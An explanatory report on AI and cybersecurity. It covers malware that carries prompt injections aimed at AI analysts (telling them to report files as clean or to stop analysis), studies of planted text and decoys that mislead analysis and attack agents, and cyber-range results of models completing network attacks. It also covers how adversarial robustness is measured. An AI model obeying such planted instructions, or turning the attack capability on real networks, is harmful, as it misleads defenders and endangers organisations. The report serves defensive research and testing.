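The first known malware with text aimed at AI analysts was less effective. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in early June 2025. It contained an instruction to abandon the analysis and report that the file was clean. The attack failed when Check Point tested the code on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both from April 2025. The program looked unfinished, so its author may have been experimenting.

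A year later, the technique had appeared in working malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals data from Macs, which the company links with high confidence to North Korean-aligned activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages about errors and failures, apparently meant to make an AI stop or refuse the analysis. The attack could therefore succeed even if the AI never labels the malware safe. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. It also mentions two other cases from attacks on software suppliers, one of which contained text intended to stop Claude Code from examining it.

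Controlled tests show that text planted in a program can mislead at least some AI agents that analyze it. Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested agents on 20 programs containing text designed to make an agent describe a different program. They developed the text to mislead Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and it did so on all 20 programs. It also misled the larger OSS-120B on 13 of them.

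They then compared two filters that inspect a tool's output before it reaches the model. On their test set, a simple pattern filter caught 60% of the malicious outputs with no false alarms. A trained classifier caught all of them, and 83% of its alarms were correct. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 outputs, only five of them malicious, so they are rough estimates at best.

The 20 attack programs were a harder test. The pattern filter caught none of them because of a small change in the planted text's formatting. The classifier still caught all 20 when it examined the list of text found in each program, but only 17 of the 24 functions containing planted text when it examined the decompiled code. An adaptive adversary both evaded the classifier and misled the model on 13 to 20 of the 20 programs, depending on which output the classifier examined.

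Planted text can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose a harmless program contains a phrase suggesting that it steals passwords. One tool lists the phrase, another shows it in the decompiled code, and a third copies it into a summary. An agent may count these as three pieces of evidence, although all three repeat the same words and nothing shows that the program steals anything. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this problem alongside ordinary prompt injection.

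In the injection test, two models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases with planted text and in none of the 40 clean cases. Marking the program's contents as data reduced the 35 unsafe proposals to 15. A separate permission check then blocked all 15 while allowing all 40 legitimate requests. But in a later test with output from real analysis tools, planted text produced no unsafe proposals, so the risk may depend heavily on the set-up.

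The evidence problem persisted with those real tools. Santos-Grueiro compared two sets of rules for deciding when a claim had enough support. One set counted each tool's output separately and accepted all 32 false claims in reports that combined several tools. For eight programs, Santos-Grueiro also examined reports from one tool at a time, and there no false claim had enough apparent support to be accepted under those rules. The other set traced each item of evidence to its origin and counted items with the same origin only once. It rejected all 32 false claims and kept all 32 true ones. The test programs came with records of each item's origin, but an analyst of unfamiliar malware would need the tools to supply them.

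## How do decoys and false leads affect AI agents?

An agent testing a network may encounter false evidence as well as planted instructions. False evidence, such as a login page with nothing behind it or a log entry for a repair nobody made, changes what the agent believes without containing any instructions. The agent then reasons as usual from a false belief and makes the wrong decision.

False evidence of this kind contains no command for a filter to catch, so the agent has to check it against something the adversary doesn't control. The false reasons that got alerts closed in Canale's tests contained no commands either.

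### The AgentLSD study

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured how decoys and false leads affect AI agents in capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. They built 11 small websites, each with a weakness that led to a flag. They did not publish the challenges until after the tests and generated a new flag for each trial, so no model could have memorised a solution.

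In the trap trials, software added one misleading item to the agent's view of the site. The weakness, the route to the flag and the flag check stayed the same, so an agent that ignored the item could succeed the same way as in the clean condition. The agents had 30 minutes, a command line and a service for checking whether a flag was correct. Nobody warned them about traps, and the traps did not adapt to their actions.

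Golinelli and colleagues first ran 605 trials without traps on six models. With the simpler of two prompts, the models captured 136 flags in 330 trials, or 41%. The researchers then ran 3,061 trials with traps on four of the models. They report results only for the simpler prompt and the five challenges that models solved most often, which cover about 1,170 of the trap trials.

The 14 traps belonged to five families, each of which invites a different mistake.

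| Trap family | Mistake it invites | Number of traps | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Pursuing a decoy target as if it were the real one | 4 | Large for the weakest model |
| Exploration bait | Searching a tempting page or file that leads nowhere | 3 | Large for the weakest model |
| False validation | Accepting a wrong result because something appears to confirm it | 3 | Moderate |
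| Time sink | Continuing with work that produces no useful evidence | 3 | Very small |
| False authority | Trusting an official-looking hint over direct evidence | 1 | Very small |

The study doesn't show whether instructions or false evidence do more harm, because some of the traps are also prompt injections and the results don't separate them from the others. It probably also understates the danger of false validation, because an agent that believed a fake flag could submit it, learn that it was wrong and carry on. A system that sorts security alerts would have no such check if it believed a false record of a repair.

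Success fell much more for some models than for others. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, lost about half to two-thirds of the successes it had in clean runs when it faced goal hijack and exploration bait, while Google's Gemma-4 31B lost almost none. DeepSeek-V4 Flash was in between.

Traps increased effort for every model. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Successful runs without traps mostly took 10 to 30 turns and 1,000 to 3,000 reasoning tokens, so a typical trap roughly doubled the work. The increase was much larger in the worst cases. On one easy database challenge, a false validation page raised Gemma's effort from about 10 turns to 49, but it still captured the flag in all five runs, so its success rate alone would not have shown the effect.

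These figures understate the full cost because they cover only successful runs, and failed runs usually cost several times more. But some of the extra effort may not have been due to deception. Adding harmless text to the pages might also have slowed the agents a little, and Golinelli and colleagues did not test this.

### Does robustness follow capability?

Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness to deception tracks capability in the clean condition. Their own results give this only weak support.

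| Model | Clean successes, all 11 challenges | Clean successes, five trap challenges | Trapped runs that visited a decoy | Success after a visit | Success without a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 of 55 | 25 of 25 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma-4 31B | 28 of 55 | 22 of 25 | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 of 55 | 24 of 25 | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 of 55 | 19 of 25 | 47% | 28% | 65% |

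Combining the last three columns gives an overall success rate with traps of about 83% for Gemma, 86% for DeepSeek and 48% for GPT-OSS. Their clean rates on the same five challenges were 88%, 96% and 76%. Traps lowered DeepSeek's rate by about 10 percentage points and GPT-OSS's by about 28, even though the two were almost tied across all 11 challenges. Gemma's rate fell the least, although its clean rate was lower than DeepSeek's.

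Without traps, GPT-5 (August 2025) solved all five of those challenges every time, the highest score of any model tested, but traps still lowered its success rate. Its result isn't directly comparable with the others because, to save money, the researchers gave it only the five traps that had lowered the other models' success rates most, all of them goal hijacks or exploration bait. Gemma's average, by contrast, includes nine milder traps.

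Some of the smaller losses may also be due to chance, because the researchers selected the challenges with the best clean results, and some of those results may have been lucky. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will solve a challenge in all five clean runs 59% of the time, and its measured success rate then cannot rise any further. GPT-OSS's losses are too large for chance to be the main explanation.

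How an agent behaves after reaching a decoy seems to matter more than whether it reaches one. DeepSeek visited decoys most often, but it did just as well when it visited them as when it didn't. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, versus roughly 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues infer that robustness depends on leaving a trap quickly. That is plausible, but causation could also run the other way, because an agent stuck for some other reason has more time to wander into decoys.

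### Deception as a defence

Defenders used decoys against human intruders long before AI agents existed. A honeypot is a system with no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is suspect. A honeytoken is a fake password or key that raises an alarm when someone tries it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) adapted the approach to AI attackers. Tracebit, which sells decoys, quotes OpenAI as advising at the Black Hat security conference that deception can slow agents by making them uncertain.

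AI agents may be easier to deceive than people. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports research by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), earlier research found that agents keep acting on traps even after saying they have recognised them.

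Decoys that agents often touch can detect an attack, but they may not stop it. In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested whether decoys can stop attacks. Seven models attacked a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud service in 773 runs of up to two hours. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, GLM-5.3, a Claude Opus model, and models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each agent began with limited access and had nine possible objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

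The comparison condition already contained ordinary decoys that raised alarms. Tracebit added nine techniques meant to waste the agents' time or steer them away from real targets, and tested them separately and together. The account had the same weaknesses in both conditions, which matters because a repaired weakness can look like a successful decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out this risk and notes that few studies compare deception with an equally hardened system without it.

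With all nine techniques in place, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23, a drop of 91%. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, describes this as cutting attack success by "up to 91%", but the figure is an average over all seven models and counts objectives, not successful runs. For an intruder who needs only one objective, the more relevant figure is the share of runs that reached at least one, which fell from 70 of 71 (99%) to 13 of 70 (19%).

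The cost of each objective rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, in the six models with complete cost records. Cost per objective is total spending divided by the number of objectives, so the fall from 2.48 objectives to 0.23 would alone multiply it by almost 11. The remaining factor, slightly more than 2, comes from higher spending by the agents. At $31 per objective, cost alone would not deter many criminals.

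Delay may be more useful to a defender. Within five minutes, 41 of 71 runs in the comparison condition had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 runs with all the techniques. One technique on its own raised GLM-5.3's average time to a first objective from 4 minutes to 31, although the model reached one in all ten runs with or without it. That technique would help a team that responds to alarms within half an hour, but not one that reads them the next morning.

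False evidence was especially effective against some models. One technique was a false report that described real targets as decoys. GPT-5.6 Cyber and the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, and in 2 of 40 when it was the only technique used. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, while real weaknesses were still open. But Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* notes that GPT-6 Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. This may be because the report named the real targets, which gave an agent that disbelieved it a list of places to attack.

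The same weakness is a problem for organisations that use AI to test their own networks. An agent that mistakes real vulnerabilities for decoys and abandons them will tell its client that the network is secure when an attacker could still get in.

### How much depends on the scaffold

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the October tests, was much harder to stop. It reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs despite all nine techniques, but its average run took 81 minutes and cost $21.77, up from 9 minutes and $5.55 before the techniques were applied. If runs are independent, it would have a 96% chance of reaching at least one objective in two attempts.

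In November, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reported a second set of tests, which ran six of the models in different software, a modified copy of ARTEX. ARTEX is a framework that directs a team of agents, and real attackers began using it in 2026. This time the comparison condition had no decoys, and 58 of its 60 runs reached an objective. The table shows the results with all nine techniques in place.

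| Model | October: runs that reached an objective | November, with the ARTEX copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| **All models** | **13 of 70 (19%)** | **11 of 59 (19%)** |

The totals are almost identical, but individual models' results differ between the two tests. GLM-5.3's apparent improvement could easily be chance. If GPT-6 Astra had been equally likely to succeed in both tests, though, a difference as large as the one in its results would appear less than once in a thousand times. Assuming that Tracebit kept the account and the traps the same, the scaffold probably caused GPT-6 Astra's change. A model's resistance to deception in one set-up may therefore be a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

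In all 59 runs in November, the agent touched a decoy. For five of the six models, the median time to first contact was under five minutes. The models that reached an objective had median times of 12 to 48 minutes to do so. A defender who acts on the first alarm would often have time to intervene.

Tracebit has an interest in these results, and there were only about ten runs for each model and technique. It also excluded runs that ended in refusals, blocks by the model's provider or technical failures. Excluding refusals makes the October results easier to interpret, because an earlier Tracebit experiment had triggered them deliberately. In that experiment, *Context Bombs* (July 2026), a decoy contained text that set off the attacking model's own safety restrictions. Across five models and 152 runs, the share that gained full control of the account fell from 57% to 5%. That method is closer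 to a planted instruction than to false evidence, and it might fail against models whose restrictions someone has removed, which Tracebit had not tested.

### When the agent expects a trap

The AgentLSD agents and those in Tracebit's July tests had no warning of deception. Tracebit's summary of the October tests mentions no warning, but some agents had reason to suspect a trap because they had read in the false report that decoys were present. Agents also recognised the simulated cloud as fake while Tracebit was developing its test environment.

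Expecting deception can hinder an attacker. *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on AI attack agents designed to cope with decoys, describes an experiment with 130 professional human testers. Those who merely heard that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which items were decoys. An AI agent might react the same way and avoid real targets. It might also check each item before using it, which would be worse for the defender.

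Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, analyses that problem with economic theory. Suppose a share $d$ of the keys an intruder finds are decoys, a real key is worth $G$ to the intruder, and using a decoy costs $L$. In this simple case, a perfectly accurate check that sets off no alarm is worth

$$\min\{(1-d)\,G,\; d\,L\}$$

If $G$ and $L$ are both $100, the check is worth $10 to the intruder when a tenth of the keys are decoys, $50 when half are, and $10 again when nine-tenths are. When half are decoys, the intruder is only just willing to use an unchecked key. If intruders couldn't check keys, a defender who wants to catch them would aim for that share because it allows the most decoys without scaring them off, but it is also the share at which checking is worth the most.

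If AI makes such checks easy, intruders may set off fewer decoys while using as many real keys. Gans shows that this can happen under some conditions, so fewer decoy alarms would not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Tracebit already finds that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its published research to end up in their training data.

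## How do AI systems fare against defended networks?

Decoys work alongside ordinary protections, such as limits on what each account can do, software that blocks suspicious programs, and staff who respond to alarms. Researchers test AI attackers against some of these protections in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack and defence exercises. The agent starts with a little access and a goal, such as control of a particular group of computers, and must move through several machines to reach it. Testers record whether it succeeded and, if they built an attack route into the network, can also count how many steps of that route it completed.

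A range is harder than a capture-the-flag puzzle because the agent has to combine many skills and recover from its mistakes over several hours. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles but completed a simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

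The meaning of a range result depends on the network's defences. If nobody is monitoring the network, a completed run shows that the agent could find and exploit a chain of weaknesses, but not that it could have finished before a security team removed it.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with a planted route of 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's estimates of how long a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. A companion range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system.

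Early in 2026, no model could complete either The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which was allowed more tokens, reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

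The table gives the number of complete attacks on these two ranges and on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI first used this autumn.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (spring) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 6 of 10 |
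| Cooling Tower | All models tested before May | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 12 of 12 |

The May results for Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026) puts GPT-5.5's result at 3 of 10, while gentic.news had earlier reported 2 of 10.

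Chance could easily explain a rise from three successes in ten to six, but the later version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done. The first version had got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office computers, so, as the AI Security Institute pointed out, its failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

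Counting only complete attacks leaves out the progress made in failed runs. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. An intruder who gets more than halfway to full control of a company's network has probably already done some harm.

These ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI had not tested Mythos Preview on a hardened network, and it concluded that it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (April 2026) went beyond AISI's results when it reported that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

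Other researchers soon reached the same limit in their tests. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, returned to puzzles that people using 2025 chatbots had found very hard. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour. The researchers concluded that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend partly on the defenders' skill.

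### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the first results from Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, so the agents had to find a route the designers had tried to rule out. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

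*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's main protections. The corporate, management and research parts had separate systems for managing accounts. Administrators used a dedicated workstation, and computers signed or encrypted the traffic they exchanged. Endpoint protection, software that looks for suspicious activity on individual computers and can block it, ran automatically. The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part.

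AISI also published a long list of conditions that affect how far the result applies elsewhere.

| Condition | In the Zero Energy tests | Likely effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection | On, without human supervision | Harder |
| Response to alerts | None, by people or by AI | Easier |
| Windows feature that isolates stored credentials | Off, because it worked poorly in the simulation | Easier |
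| Security updates | None from September 2026 or later | Easier |
| Starting access | No login details, but more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Easier |
| The models' own cyber safeguards | Off | Easier |
| Internet access for the agent | None | Harder |
| Cloud services and real users | None | Could go either way |

The agents' starting access matters most for interpreting the result. AISI had misconfigured the network, so the agents could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI therefore describes the test as one of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the next version of the test will assess an attacker outside the network separately from one already inside.

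Cloud services and real users could make a network easier or harder to attack. They give an intruder more ways in, including people to deceive, but they also make the network larger and more confusing to move through.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in 11, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut the twelfth short. AISI excluded that run from the success rate, which is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, because the fault was unrelated to the attack. Counting the run as a failure would make the rate 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

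AISI credits GPT-6.2 Astra's success to behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the success, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI allowed per attempt on The Last Ones in April.

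According to Constantin, the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's public release. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and gave approved security users a version that refuses less. The 12 successes therefore don't measure how often a criminal using the public version would succeed. A refusal halfway through an attack also makes the run fail, unless the attacker can get around it.

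However, AISI considers the results a lower bound on what the models can do. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a skilled person directing the agent might have improved them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Does inconsistency still limit AI attackers?

In the spring, the best model failed seven times in ten on a weakly defended network. That inconsistency was somewhat reassuring, because a criminal might hesitate to rely on such a model. Even then, failed runs mattered little to an attacker who could retry without being caught, and The Last Ones did not penalize them.

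Zero Energy offers little of that reassurance for a network where an intruder has a foothold and nobody responds to alerts. Between them, the two Astra models succeeded there in all 23 finished runs.

The change was also abrupt. On The Last Ones, models went from never succeeding to succeeding three times in ten, and then six. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra. Defenders may not get a period of unreliable attacks as a warning before reliable ones begin.

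GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but it was less consistent in tests run by Irregular, a security testing company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 59% of the time on average in scenarios that require a whole attack from planning to completion, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at the medium level and 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite.

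The strongest models' success plausibly now varies more between targets than between attempts at the same target. If so, an attacker gains more from trying many organisations than from trying one repeatedly, and a defender can't infer much from a failed attack on another company. Irregular's averages are consistent with both this pattern and its reverse.

The time an attack takes also varies considerably, even when the outcome is the same. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. On Zero Energy these differences affected only the cost, but they would matter a great deal if someone were monitoring the network.

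Suppose, purely for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour of an attack and stops the attack as soon as it does. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would finish unnoticed about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20% of the time, and one lasting 5 hours 18 minutes about 57% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on an unwatched range could therefore have very different success rates on a watched one. A model that got faster would also become more dangerous, even if its score on the unwatched range was already perfect.

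Real organisations are often easier targets than Zero Energy. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) notes that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in using basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

### AI on both sides

Tests with an AI defender are rarer and mostly older. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two AI teams. Each team used two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), one to attack the opponent's machine and one to protect its own. Both machines had the same weaknesses. The platform regularly checked whether each machine's services still worked, so a team could not win by switching off its own services.

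| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept the opponent out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

A single patch doesn't always make a defense successful, because the machine may have other flaws, and a patch that interrupts a service can cost a business as much as a minor intrusion. The defenders seem to be well ahead if one patch counts as success, but 14 of the 25 teams that patched something failed to keep their services fully available (sometimes because of another change to the machine). Opponents broke into the machines of 4 of the remaining 11 teams.

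Balassone and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against the idea that AI favours attackers. They found no statistically significant difference between the 28.3% of teams that broke in and the 15.2% that defended completely. This is weak evidence of equality, because with so few matches even a nearly twofold difference is hard to distinguish from chance. The two rates also measure rather different achievements, since the defender began with full control of its machine while the attacker knew only that machine's network address. And some of the seven complete defences may be due more to a weak attacker than to a good patch, since the count includes matches in which the opponent never found a way in.

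The attackers were generally weak. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in draws, most often because neither side captured anything and both kept their services running. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. A repeat with current models could favour either side, because newer models are much better at attacking and, as the tests on source code showed, at finding flaws to repair. The finding most likely to last is that a defence agent needs to be judged on whether the business still works afterwards.

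The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the contest, and their paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind.

### Choosing the settings of protective software

Defenders also have to configure the products they buy. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records activity on each computer, raises alerts and can block programs or cut a machine off from the network. Microsoft's product has more than 100 basic settings, which would allow more than 10³⁰ combinations even if each setting had only two options.

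*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) presents a framework for testing AI agents that choose these settings. An automated attacker called NodeZero first attacks a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender. The AI defender receives a record of the attack and picks settings to change. The framework applies the changes, NodeZero attacks again, and the defender sees how the results changed. Prinos and Brush tested two models as defenders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small security model Foundation-Sec-8B, but they treat their scores as a demonstration and put more weight on what they learned about measurement.

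The main difficulty in the tests was working out what had stopped an attack. Microsoft Defender has its own automation, which can lock accounts and isolate machines without instructions. If NodeZero fails after the AI defender changes a setting, either the new setting or Microsoft's automation may have stopped it. A benchmark that credited every blocked attack to the AI defender would therefore overstate the defender's skill. Because the automation's behaviour also varied during the tests, comparing attacks before and after a change could make a helpful change look harmful, or the reverse.

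In early trials, alerts left over from earlier attacks raised the machines' risk rating, which led Defender to cut off later attacks automatically. Several runs in a row produced almost no useful data. Prinos and Brush now clear the old alerts and reset the machines between runs.

Starting the range afresh for each attempt is sensible experimental practice, but it can't measure how earlier attempts affect later ones, which could matter a lot to a real attacker. When a network keeps a record of failed attempts, later attempts become harder, and the usual calculation for retries overestimates the chance of success. Failed attempts can also help the attacker. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had left behind on the same target. Whether retries get easier or harder probably depends on how well the defender cleans up after each one.

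The early trials are only suggestive. NodeZero is a commercial testing product, and its attacks may be easier to recognise than those of a model that invents its own methods. Endpoint protection also doesn't guarantee much by itself. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier assessment of eleven commercial products, most of which neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the test attacks. Endpoint protection that is switched on, as in Zero Energy, can therefore be anything from a minor obstacle to a serious one.

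Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and would benefit if the product became a standard opponent for testing defences. Separately, a defender that adjusts its settings after each NodeZero attack may learn to stop NodeZero in particular, so a fair test would end with an attacker the defender had not faced before.

### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh writes that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice for IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

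Exposing less to the internet makes it harder for an intruder to gain a foothold. This is sound advice, but AISI's configuration error largely removed the foothold stage from the test, so Zero Energy provides little evidence about how much reducing exposure would help against these models. Fast updates close known flaws but may do less against a model that can find new ones.

Both measures suit the attacks organisations are already seeing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had noticed more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which involved new weaknesses. The attackers mostly combined publicly available attack frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

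Defenders find it harder to move quickly than attackers do, because they have to keep the business running. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took less than a day. By contrast, Prinos and Brush say Microsoft recommends running each new protective setting for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and making exceptions for essential programs before enforcing it.

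## How can reliability against an adversary be measured?

Published tests give at least three rates for how often prompt injection works on Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). In a public contest, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. When researchers replayed contest attacks that had already worked on some model, 2.5% succeeded. In a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. All three rates may be accurate because the attacks and the number of tries differed, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

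### What the adversary knows and controls

A sound test starts with a written account of what the adversary can see and change, and what counts as a win. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives such an account for the contest. Participants controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a file. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. The limit doesn't apply to longer attacks, since neither side had a second turn.

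*AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test suite that CAISI used for its hijacking tests, reports that attacks worked slightly better when they correctly named the user and the model, but much worse when they guessed wrong.

The attacker's route matters more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) with about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent processed. The 3.77% figure is the relevant one for an alert sorter or a code reviewer, because outsiders reach those systems through logs and files.

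A test of reliability also has to resemble the work the system will do. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in live contests where they had to attack and defend at once.

### The same task, clean and under attack

The tester then runs each task in the clean condition and again with the adversary present, keeping the model, scaffold, budget and grading the same. Without the clean runs, nobody can tell whether the adversary caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway.

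Task success and attack success should be reported separately. A hijacked agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's, so task success alone would miss the attack. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. Measuring only attack success would make an agent that refuses all work look reliable, because it can't be hijacked.

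Tasks that a model fails even without an adversary can't show how much failure an adversary adds, and including them dilutes the measured effect. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, by Yan, describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities in which the agent receives an input that crashes a program and has to turn it into full control. Claude Mythos succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities with the system's standard protections off and 45 with them on. Over all 898, its success rate fell from 17.5% to 5.0%, or 12.5 percentage points. But that total includes 741 vulnerabilities that the model failed to exploit even with the protections off. If the 45 successes are all among the original 157, the protections stopped 71% of the exploits that worked without them.

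Testers should therefore measure how much an adversary raises the failure rate on tasks the model can solve. But as with the AgentLSD challenges, selecting tasks by their clean results may include some that the model solved by luck. If the model has a 50% chance on every task and the tester keeps those it solved in one clean run, it will fail about half of them next time, even without an adversary. Testers can correct for this by doing a new set of clean runs on the selected tasks and comparing the adversarial runs with those.

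Attack success rates have a similar problem. CAISI found that hijacked agents rarely completed a malicious task that required stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The agents may have resisted, or the task may have been too complicated for them. A tester could tell which explanation is right by having the legitimate user request the same steps in a sandbox. If the agent still fails, its low attack success rate is not evidence of security, and a more capable successor might be easier to exploit.

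Each condition needs several runs because both agents and attacks are inconsistent, and one success doesn't show that an attacker can depend on an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the same models they had worked on before, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

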